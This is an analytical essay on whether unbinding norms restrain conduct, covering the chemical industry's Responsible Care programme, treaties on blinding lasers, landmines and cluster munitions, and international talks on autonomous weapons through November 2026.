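Outsiders can see whether a firm belongs to a programme more easily than they can judge its conduct. After an accident or a lawsuit, a member can therefore cite the code as proof that it followed accepted practice. This protection is most useful to the firms with the most to hide, a problem that economists call adverse selection.

Suppose membership in an industry programme costs a firm $500,000 a year in paperwork and cuts its expected bill for lawsuits, inspections and protests by a fifth. A dirty firm that expects to pay $10 million saves $2 million, so it joins. A clean firm that expects to pay $1 million saves only $200,000, so it stays out. If the programme expelled firms that exceeded an emissions limit, and the dirty firm needed $4 million of new equipment a year to meet that limit, it would no longer gain by joining. Outsiders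 could also infer from membership that a firm was cleaner, which would make membership more valuable to clean firms.

Members may also relax after joining because they face less pressure to improve. Economists call this moral hazard, and it would explain slower progress even if the original members had been no dirtier than other firms.

King and Lenox's results fit this account, but they do not show that the code itself attracted dirty firms. The trade association was founded in 1872, and in 1989 it required its members to accept the code or leave. The comparison for 1990 therefore mostly shows which firms already belonged. Firms that joined over the next six years were not noticeably dirtier than existing members, and clean firms did not rush to leave.

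Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one firm's accident did less damage to other chemical firms after the industry created its programme. Limiting such damage was one of the programme's purposes, but it also left members with less to fear from one another's mistakes, and perhaps less reason to police them.

The American nuclear power industry, by contrast, set up an institute to inspect reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute could take its findings to the government's nuclear regulator. It did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary code may need well-informed outsiders to administer penalties. A trade association has trouble punishing its own members, partly because competition law limits what rival companies may do to one another.

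### Outside certification

The chemical industry responded to the criticism. In 2002 a representative of Responsible Care told the Duke Chronicle, a student newspaper, that a modern management system had replaced the old codes (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005 members also had to hire independent auditors. King wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that the changes seemed to have had a positive effect.

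Later research has not supported this. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants inside and outside the programme from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

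A likely reason is that the auditors check whether a company has a system for managing its environmental performance but do not require any particular level of emissions, so a heavily polluting plant can pass if its paperwork is good. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers 2024* (2024), from the same trade association under its new name, reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 plants. Members' emissions of sulphur oxides had fallen by 45% since 2017, but their emissions of hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2%, while the number of plants reporting such pollutants had grown by 14%.

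### The four questions applied to gene splicing and chemical plants

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists under the recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–75 | Yes | Yes, some were already planning the experiments | Yes, but for only seven months | In part, through fear for their own safety and of legislation |
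| Chemical firms under Responsible Care, 1990–96 | Yes, for cuts beyond what the law required | Able to cut pollution, and tempted to avoid the cost | Emissions fell, but no faster than at other firms | Largely, through public pressure and more efficient production |

The moratorium is the better evidence that an unwritten rule can stop people from developing something. However, each scientist gave up little by complying, because the delay was short, applied to everyone, and was due for review at a conference early the following year. A chemical firm that cut its pollution, by contrast, had to pay for new equipment without knowing whether its competitors would do the same.

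Judging by the comparison with non-members, Responsible Care probably did little to reduce pollution. The moratorium can't be tested this way, because everyone seems to have joined it. The best evidence that the letter mattered is that before it appeared, scientists were asking Cohen for plasmids to use in tumour-virus experiments, and they are not known to have gone ahead with those experiments until the moratorium was over.

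## Blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions: the conduct of states that never signed

Between 1995 and 2008, governments negotiated treaties against blinding lasers, antipersonnel landmines and cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on mines and cluster munitions. Such a ban is only a norm for states that have not joined it, so their conduct helps to show what a norm with wide international support can do when states have no duty to obey it.

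### Blinding lasers

American forces used lasers to guide bombs in the Vietnam War, and armies later used them to measure distances. By the 1980s engineers could also build a portable laser that would burn the retina of someone a kilometre or more away. The victim would have no warning, and doctors could do little to restore their sight. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser. In 1995 Norinco, a Chinese state company, was advertising a laser that it said could injure enemy soldiers' eyes at two to three kilometres.

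Sweden and Switzerland had proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then brought together doctors, lawyers and officers to study them. The Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, appealed to the public conscience named in the Martens Clause. The obvious objection was that it seemed odd to forbid soldiers to blind enemies they may lawfully kill. Supporters of a ban replied that many wounded soldiers recover, whereas the lasers' victims would be blind for life, and that an army would gain little from blinding people it could shoot.

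The Pentagon at first resisted a ban, but in September 1995 it renounced lasers designed to blind people permanently. In October it cancelled its rifle laser, and states adopted a protocol banning such weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members decide by consensus. The United States did not ratify the protocol until 2009, but it is not known to have issued blinding lasers to its troops before then. North Korea, which has never joined the protocol, reportedly pointed a Norinco laser at two American helicopters in 2003 without injuring the crews.

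Armies gave up very little under the protocol, which forbids them to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind but lets them develop and store such weapons. They kept their rangefinders and bomb-guidance lasers, even though these can blind people by accident, and they may still use lasers against an enemy's optical equipment. Rich armies also had a selfish reason to want the ban, because a weaker enemy with cheap lasers would threaten their pilots and gunners.

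Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the protocol on blinding lasers because states agreed to it before the weapon had spread. The 1899 declaration on gas shells also came early, but it failed once an army wanted to use gas. No army is known to have wanted blinding lasers as badly, so the protocol has never faced a comparable test.

### Landmines outside the treaty

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it or comes near, so nobody decides at that moment whom it will harm. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, also called the Ottawa Convention, forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer such mines. Armies had relied on mines for decades, so giving them up was a larger sacrifice than giving up blinding lasers.

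Trade changed the most. Human Rights Watch (2024) credits the treaty with a drop in production and a "virtual end" to transfers. More than fifty countries once made antipersonnel mines, but Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) lists only twelve, all outside the treaty, that still develop, produce or acquire them or have not ruled out doing so. Of these, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively making or developing mines, and Iran had recently advertised them for export. These figures come from campaigners who want the ban to succeed and have no power to inspect factories.

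Non-members also support the treaty in votes that don't oblige them to do anything. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) reports that 173 states voted for the UN General Assembly's annual resolution in favour of the treaty in December 2024. Fourteen abstained, and only Russia voted against. Singapore, one of the twelve countries on the list of producers, voted in favour while defending its right to acquire arms for self-defence.

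The norm has had less influence on governments at war. India and Pakistan laid huge numbers of mines along their border when they nearly went to war in 2001–02. Myanmar's army has used mines every year since the campaign began its annual reports in 1999, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Iran and North Korea have recently laid mines along their borders. The Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar in 2025, the most of any country for the third year running. The army's opponents there also use mines widely. Worldwide, mines and unexploded munitions killed or injured at least 6,929 people that year, 84% of them civilians.

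### American policy since 1991

The United States last used antipersonnel mines on any scale in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991, according to the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. Its only known use since then was a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Congress halted exports of the mines in 1992, and American factories stopped making them in 1997.

Presidents nevertheless kept changing the rules. Stimson counts seven landmine policies since 1996. In 2014 President Obama ruled out using mines outside the Korean Peninsula, and the White House said it hoped "ultimately" to join the treaty (DoD News, 2014). American officials had long argued that they needed mines to defend South Korea. Stimson responds that the mines in the demilitarised zone now belong to South Korean forces and do not prevent the United States from joining.

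President Trump lifted Obama's landmine restrictions in 2020. The White House argued that they could put American troops at "a severe disadvantage", according to HSToday's *Trump Administration Loosens Obama-Era Restrictions on Land Mine Use*. President Biden restored most of them in 2022 and promised not to export mines. ScheerPost reports that Biden's White House cited the harm to civilians and contrasted American policy with Russia's "irresponsible" use of mines.

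In November 2024 Biden approved sending antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, against his own policy, and a second transfer followed in December. Russian infantry were advancing on foot in small groups, and American officials thought mines would slow them down. Supporters also argued that these mines were safer because they destroy themselves after a set time. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, replies that the mechanism often fails.

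A memo from the Department of War (2025), which Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 2 December, then removed all geographic limits on mine use. It describes mines as a "force multiplier", lets regional commanders approve their use in major conflicts and other exceptional circumstances, and orders officials to stop destroying mines that still work. Hegseth asked for a permanent policy within 90 days and put interim rules into force immediately.

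Even these rules limit American forces to mines that destroy themselves within 30 days and have a backup that deactivates them. This is stricter than the law. A 1996 protocol to the CCW, which binds the United States, requires mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves, but allows longer-lasting mines in marked and guarded fields. Public disgust at mines that kill farmers decades after a war probably contributed to the American rule, although the rule also protects American soldiers who may have to cross the same ground.

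### Cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives. Some fail to explode and lie on the ground like mines. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans all cluster munitions, and Norwegian People's Aid reports in *Record clearance of cluster munitions achieved* that no member has ever used one.

That record is less impressive because the states most likely to use cluster munitions mostly stayed out of the treaty banning them. Mines Action Canada names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, all of them outside that treaty. Thailand fired cluster munitions at Cambodia in 2025, although it had joined the landmine treaty. Iran used them repeatedly against Israel in 2026. Humanity & Inclusion (2026) reports 1,063 casualties worldwide in 2025, the second-highest annual total since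 monitoring began.

In 2008 the United States adopted its own policy of ending, after 2018, its forces' use of cluster munitions that left more than 1% of their small explosives unexploded. The Pentagon abandoned this deadline in 2017 because it did not have enough replacements.

In February 2022, the White House press secretary said that Russia's apparent use of cluster munitions in Ukraine might be a war crime. In July 2023, Biden sent American cluster shells to Ukraine, waiving a congressional limit on exporting shells with high failure rates. Ukraine was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition, and the United States could not yet make enough. Britain, Canada and Spain, all members of the treaty, distanced themselves from the decision, but several more shipments followed. Ukraine promised not to fire the shells into cities and to record where it used them. The norm may have helped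 produce these conditions, but it did not prevent the transfer.

Campaigners also put pressure on the companies that made cluster munitions. From 2005, Norway's state oil fund excluded several producers, and in 2007 Belgium banned investment in them. Singapore Technologies Engineering said in 2015 that it no longer made cluster munitions or antipersonnel mines. In 2016 Textron, the last American manufacturer, said it would stop too. The White House had just held up a shipment to Saudi Arabia, and the company cited falling orders and the political difficulty of getting foreign sales approved.

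Textron also made Cessna aircraft and Bell helicopters, so it could give up a small, unpopular product without much loss. Investors have far less influence over Russian arms factories, which depend on the state. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the Pentagon has moved ahead with cluster munitions since Textron's withdrawal.

### Russia's neighbours leave

In March 2025, Lithuania became the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty, although it had no stockpile of the weapons. That month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. They cited the growing military threat to NATO members that border Russia and Belarus, and wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister announced similar plans in April, but said the country faced no immediate military threat.

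States must give six months' notice before leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated that they will make mines again. Lebanon joined during a conflict on its own territory. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) puts the treaty's membership at 162.

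The five governments acted more from fear of future war than at their generals' request. Landmine Monitor reports that Latvia's armed forces had advised in January 2024 against leaving. Their commander said that more modern weapons could have the same or a stronger effect. Estonia's commander told parliament in December 2024 that the country did not currently need to leave, and Finland's military had said in 2022 that it did not consider mines a critical capability. Norway also borders Russia, though in the remote far north, and it stayed in both treaties.

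The Mine Ban Treaty does not let a member complete its withdrawal during an armed conflict, so Ukraine, already at war, declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty instead. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, because Russia had promised in 1994 not to use force against it. But Landmine Monitor says that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances" and that governments wrote it with war in mind. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* reports that Norway, Austria and at least four other members filed formal objections. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* reports that the members agreed in December 2025 that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation".

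The members were gentler with the five countries that left lawfully. *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States* (Donmez, 2025) describes widespread expressions of "regret" at the same meeting. Landmine Monitor had already called other members' public reaction "relatively muted".

Members of the cluster munitions treaty met in Laos from 14 to 18 September 2026. The chair had circulated a draft declaration on behalf of 112 member states. *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (Fruet, 2026) lists the conference alongside talks that autumn on autonomous weapons in Geneva and on a range of arms issues in New York.

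### Did the norm hold only while nobody needed the weapon?

A sceptic would say that states kept to these norms only while they had no use for the weapons. The United States gave up mines in wars where its own forces were usually advancing, then supplied them to Ukraine when the Ukrainian army was struggling to hold its lines. It sent cluster shells when ordinary ones ran short. Ukraine used mines even though a treaty bound it not to, so it would be surprising if a norm alone had restrained countries in a similar position.

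The withdrawals make the norm look even weaker. Estonia, Latvia and Finland left because they might need mines in a future war, although their own armed forces had recently seen no pressing need for them.

Defenders of the norm answer that it still makes these weapons harder to use. Dagmar Matúšů, speaking for Norwegian People's Aid in June 2026, told members of the Mine Ban Treaty that its stigma reached "far beyond States Parties alone" (Matúšů (2026), in *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention Geneva, 15-18 June 2026*). The collapse of the mine trade, the limits on American mines and the conditions on Ukraine's cluster shells support this. Governments that want mines today have few foreign suppliers, and any government that seeks to export them risks being compared with Russia.

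Both views are partly right, but about different decisions. In peacetime, the norm seems to have discouraged trade and manufacture by making products with few buyers more trouble than they were worth. In war, it has mostly changed how weapons are designed or supplied, and has rarely kept them from an army that expected to gain from them. Even this modest influence depends on other states objecting, and members objected less strongly to the five withdrawals than to Ukraine's suspension.

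### The four questions applied to the United States and landmines

| Case | Free of a binding duty? | Able and tempted? | Held back under pressure? | Do other explanations suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using mines since 1991 | Yes, of any ban, although a protocol limits how it may use them | Able, but seldom tempted | Yes, apart from one incident, but under little pressure | Largely, through the danger to its own troops |
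| Exporting mines, 1992–2024 | Not at first, because Congress imposed the halt | Able, but hardly tempted until Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 | Yes, for more than two years of that war, then no | In part, through low demand |
| Making new mines since 1997 | Yes | Able, but with little need | Little pressure | Largely, through its existing stock |

American forces had doubts about mines well before the treaty. They scattered nearly 118,000 in the 1991 Gulf War, but some commanders were reluctant to use them because they might injure American troops or slow their advance. In 2002 Congress's audit office reported no evidence that these mines had achieved their military purpose. In Afghanistan and Iraq, American forces spent years trying to move safely along roads their enemies had mined. Mines' limited military value therefore explains much of the American record on using them.

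A lack of military use explains less about why the United States wrote its restraint into policy, since an army can leave a weapon it does not need in storage without promising anything. Obama and Biden both made promises, with an exception for Korea, where they thought mines might matter most. In 2024, a few months of Russian advances led officials to drop the promise not to export mines.

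## Autonomous weapons since 2012: the appeal to public conscience and what states did

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. They are a harder test of public conscience than blinding lasers because several powerful armies want them, whereas armies gave up little when they renounced the lasers.

Some autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The Phalanx gun, which the US Navy began using in 1980, can detect and shoot down incoming missiles by itself, and Israel's Harpy drone searches for enemy radar and dives into it. These weapons caused little controversy because they mainly attack missiles and equipment. But as software improved, campaigners began to worry about machines that would choose which people to kill. In November 2012 they published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on such weapons before anyone built them. Two days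 later the Pentagon issued its first policy on autonomous weapons. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and began formal talks in 2017.

### The case under the Martens Clause

In 2018 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic argued that autonomous weapons fail both the humanity and the conscience parts of the Martens Clause. They relied on the clause because no treaty deals specifically with these weapons. Armies must already distinguish civilians from soldiers and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians, but the diplomats who wrote those rules did not imagine a machine deciding whom to attack.

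According to the argument from humanity, people treat one another humanely because compassion motivates them and legal and ethical judgment lets them work out how to do less harm. A soldier may see that an enemy is trying to surrender, or that killing a lone sentry would achieve nothing. Most people are also instinctively reluctant to kill. A machine has no such feelings, and Human Rights Watch expected its programming to work poorly in unforeseen situations. The group added that even a machine that protected civilians well would violate human dignity, because it would reduce its targets to objects without understanding what a life is worth.

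Human Rights Watch looked at the views of the public, experts and governments to find out what public conscience required. Most respondents in several surveys opposed autonomous weapons, and scientists, religious leaders and companies had condemned them. By July 2018, 26 states supported a ban, and more than a hundred wanted a legally binding agreement of some kind. Almost every state that spoke at the CCW meeting that April stressed the need for human control over the use of force. Human Rights Watch treated a requirement of "meaningful human control" as equivalent to a ban on weapons that lacked it.

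Governments can agree on human control but mean very different things by it. Suppose an officer orders a drone to spend an hour looking for tanks in a valley and to attack any it finds. Some governments would call that control, because the officer chose the place, the time and the kind of target. Campaigners would reply that nobody decided to attack the particular vehicle the drone hit.

The argument about compassion is also weaker than the argument about dignity. Supporters of the weapons reply that machines also lack the fear and anger that lead soldiers to kill civilians. Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. If tests showed that a drone misidentified fewer civilians than soldiers did, much of the first complaint would no longer hold.

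Better software would not resolve the complaint about dignity. Critics of that complaint can still point out that an artillery shell doesn't understand the value of life either, and few people think shells are illegal for that reason. But a person decides where to fire a shell. Landmines are a closer comparison because nobody decides whom they will kill. Most states have banned antipersonnel mines, although mainly because mines kept killing civilians after wars had ended.

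### Doubts about conscience and about new law

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, helped found a committee of academics that campaigns against military robots, so he is a sympathetic critic. In *Ethics as a source of law* (2017), he asked how to identify the public conscience. A poll records what people think when asked, which may not be the considered moral judgment that "conscience" suggests. But counting only well-considered opinion brings back Meron's problem of whose conscience counts, and philosophers who have studied autonomous weapons for years still disagree about them.

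Human Rights Watch partly accepted the distinction, since it thought experts' open letters reflected conscience "even better than surveys do". Experts know more about the technology, but those who sign open letters choose to do so, and experts who see no problem have less reason to write one. Weapons designers and military lawyers are also experts, and many of them disagree with the campaigners.

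Tyler Evans, writing in the *Hofstra Law Review*, called the Martens Clause a "tenuous but discernible threat" to the plans of states that want autonomous weapons. To show that a weapon breaks the ordinary rules on protecting civilians, a lawyer has to examine how it works and what it does. On a broad reading of the clause, public conscience could be grounds for condemning the whole category before any such weapon exists. That is why the clause attracts campaigners, but the broad reading is the one courts have been least willing to adopt.

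Governments that oppose a treaty mostly say that existing law is enough. According to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), summarising Guardian reporting, the United States largely favours letting each state impose its own controls in line with humanitarian law. American diplomats have also argued that automation could make attacks more accurate. Russia, whose delegate proposed the Martens Clause in 1899, has told the CCW that humanity and public conscience cannot by themselves justify restricting a weapon.

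Existing law already covers the worst weapons. For example, a commander would break it by releasing a drone in a town knowing that it could not tell soldiers from civilians. It is harder to hold anyone responsible when a weapon passes its tests and then attacks a school bus. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a court might be unable to convict the commander, the programmer or anyone else. The state would still owe compensation, but that gives individual officers less reason to be careful than the risk of prosecution would. Existing law also does not specify how much testing is enough or how long a weapon may search for targets by itself.

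### Polls and experiments

In a 2017 poll of 23 countries by the polling company Ipsos, 56% of respondents opposed using autonomous weapons in war and 24% supported it. In December 2018, an Ipsos poll of 26 countries, commissioned by campaigners for a ban, found 61% opposed, 22% in favour and 17% unsure. In that poll, opposition was 60% in China, 59% in Russia, 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States, all of which were developing the technology. India was the main exception, with 50% in favour. Ipsos polled 28 countries around the end of 2020 and found about the same overall level of opposition.

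In 2018, Ipsos also asked opponents for their reasons. Two-thirds said machines should not be allowed to kill because this would cross a moral line, and just over half said the weapons would be unaccountable. Many opponents therefore seem to have shared the campaigners' moral objection rather than worrying only that the weapons would malfunction.

The question described the weapons as able to choose and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones that people operate. It did not mention an enemy that already had them, or soldiers whose lives they might save. In *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz, an American political scientist who later worked on the Pentagon's policy, used two survey experiments on Americans to test whether such details matter. In one, respondents became significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons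 if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. In the other, they became much more willing to use them if doing so would protect American troops.

Later work found that beliefs about errors matter too. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) told Americans different things about how often autonomous weapons would make mistakes compared with weapons under human control, and this changed how strongly the respondents objected. The study found only limited evidence that people who cared about dignity were more likely to oppose the weapons. This does not quite contradict the Ipsos findings, because someone can sincerely choose a moral reason from a list while being influenced by something else.

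As with nuclear weapons, people can sincerely oppose autonomous weapons in general and still make an exception to protect soldiers or match an enemy. But those exceptions would cover most wars, because armies usually think their soldiers are in danger and their enemies are catching up.

### What a poll can prove in law

A poll cannot establish a rule of customary law, because the respondents are private people, not states. On the narrow reading of the Martens Clause, a poll therefore proves nothing. On the moderate reading, it might help a judge choose between two possible meanings of a rule, but only if the rule is unclear. It could be direct evidence that a weapon is illegal only on the broad reading.

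Even then, 61% opposition would be hard to rely on. It is a clear majority, but nearly two in five respondents did not oppose the weapons, and nobody has said how large a majority public conscience requires. A government could also commission its own poll, mention protecting its soldiers' lives in the question, and get a different result.

General Assembly resolutions are better evidence under Judge Shahabuddeen's test, and states have adopted several on autonomous weapons by huge majorities. But the resolution he cited condemned nuclear war outright. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023), by contrast, describes the first resolution on autonomous weapons as stressing an "urgent need" to address the concerns they raise and asking governments for their views. A state could vote for that without thinking the weapons immoral. Lawyers who defend autonomous weapons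 can also cite the demand for a new treaty as evidence that existing law does not forbid these weapons.

Polls probably have more influence on politicians than on judges. A minister whose voters oppose autonomous weapons by two to one has a reason to support a treaty, or at least to avoid attacking one in public. Nearly every government now says it favours some form of human control, and public dislike of weapons without it is one likely reason.

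### What armies have done

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had taken part in attacks on retreating forces in Libya the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator. It did not show that they chose their own targets on that occasion or that they killed anyone, though newspapers described the attacks as the first time a machine had hunted people by itself.

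The war in Ukraine has provided the strongest incentive to build autonomous weapons. Both armies jam the radio signals between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone is much more likely to hit. Many drones can now lock on to a target that a pilot has chosen and follow it for the last few hundred metres after the signal fails. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker said its drones had also carried out a small number of attacks without a human operator. Ukrainian intelligence has since described a Russian drone, the V2U, that searches for and selects targets by itself.

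News reports often mix autonomous weapons with ordinary drones. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) begins with autonomous weapons and then describes drone attacks across Ukraine and Sudan, but most military drones still have human pilots. Activists quoted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) say that armed drones that can strike independently have been used in a few cases, but that no army has introduced them widely.

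AI can also choose targets for people to attack. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. The officers said that it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians and that they knew about a tenth of its identifications were wrong. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving an attack. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists and said its software only helped analysts compare intelligence from different sources.

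If the officers' account is right, a person approved every strike, so Lavender was not part of an autonomous weapon under the usual definition. A treaty that required only human approval would have permitted its use. But someone who approves a name in 20 seconds exercises little of the compassion and judgment that Human Rights Watch had in mind.

### National policies

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them. Some systems are exempt, including ones that defend ships and bases under human supervision, and the deputy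 secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

Unlike the 1925 ban on using gas, this policy can stop a weapon at the development stage. But the officials who apply it work for the department that wants the weapon, and they may approve anything they consider lawful, reliable and useful. The directive has never prohibited autonomous weapons. In October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command (Stanciuc, 2026, *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*).

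China announced in 2018 that it supported a ban on using autonomous weapons, though not on developing them. It then defined them as weapons that nobody could switch off, that killed indiscriminately, and that learned on their own to go beyond what their makers had intended. Militaries would have little reason to want such a weapon, so the ban would have restricted China very little.

### Declarations and summits

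In 2019 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons, that people must remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that states should review new weapons for legality. These were fairly easy to accept because they mostly restated existing duties. The principles did not specify what a person must know or do before a machine attacks.

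The United States launched its own declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty states eventually joined. They promised to test their systems, train the people who use them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but American officials removed that passage before other states joined in November. The declaration does not bind anyone or rule out any weapon, and neither Russia nor China signed it.

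The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits on military AI, each of which ended with a non-binding text:

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

The first text was short and general, and the second and third were more detailed, which may explain some of the lost support. Disputes between the United States and its European allies probably also contributed in 2026. But soft law is supposed to attract states that are not ready for a treaty, and after three years this process had lost the support of the two countries with the most advanced military AI.

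### Votes at the General Assembly

Support for action at the United Nations hardly changed over the same period. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 164 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 161 in 2024. In 2025, 156 states voted for a text that asked the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The full Assembly adopted it that December by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that the committee approved another resolution in October 2026, with 163 states in favor.

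The opponents are few but important. Russia voted against the resolutions from the start, and India opposed the first one. China and Israel abstained in 2023 and 2024. The United States voted for the resolutions in both those years but against the one in 2025.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) also lists Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland, Romania and Ukraine among the states that abstained in 2024. Four of them later left the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia. The same fear may explain their abstentions, but the venue may also have mattered, because the resolution arranged talks in New York and some governments preferred to keep the subject in Geneva.

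### The Geneva conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to agree on a treaty by the end of 2026. In August of that year, the UN and the Red Cross again called for urgent rules. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the warning that "We are now dangerously close to crossing a moral red line". On 5 September, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

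The CCW's review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, could have started negotiations. On 22 October, fifty states, including Ireland, Brazil, France and Germany, had called for a strict mandate under which experts would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft protocol that year. Around a hundred states supported binding rules by the time of the conference, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one objection was enough to stop negotiations.

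On the first day, Russia refused to accept the agenda because of a dispute over the European Union's right to speak as an observer, so delegates spent the week in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France and Germany had both joined the October call, but France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany proposed an "international instrument" instead of a binding protocol.

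*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces changes to the wording over the last two nights. Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and he blames both countries. On Thursday evening, some delegates wanted to replace "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". By Friday afternoon, the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then made one concession after another, until the text provided only for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.

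Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. An hour later, the chair announced a deal. Over the next two years, experts will draft an instrument by consensus and report back in 2028. States did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

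Their reactions depended partly on what they had feared. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised an achievement but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half empty. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, had wanted stronger rules but said on the last day, "We cannot leave the table with empty hands" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline*).

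The mandate keeps a binding protocol possible and gives governments a text to argue about. But Russia and the United States can each veto the result in 2028, and neither had to promise anything in return for the delay. Meanwhile, armies can keep building the weapons the instrument might restrict.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate without its opponents, as other states did for landmines and cluster munitions. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do so if the CCW remains blocked. Such a treaty would come sooner and could be much stricter, but most of the states that make the weapons would probably not join. The landmine treaty helped end the open trade in landmines even among states that never joined. A similar effect is less likely for autonomous weapons, because manufacturers can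 build much of an autonomous drone from commercial cameras, chips and software.

### Washington and Beijing on human control

The most powerful governments have made some promises to each other outside these talks. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment was narrow, and neither country had an obvious reason to want a machine to make that decision.

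Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026) that the written statements released after the talks did not mention this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

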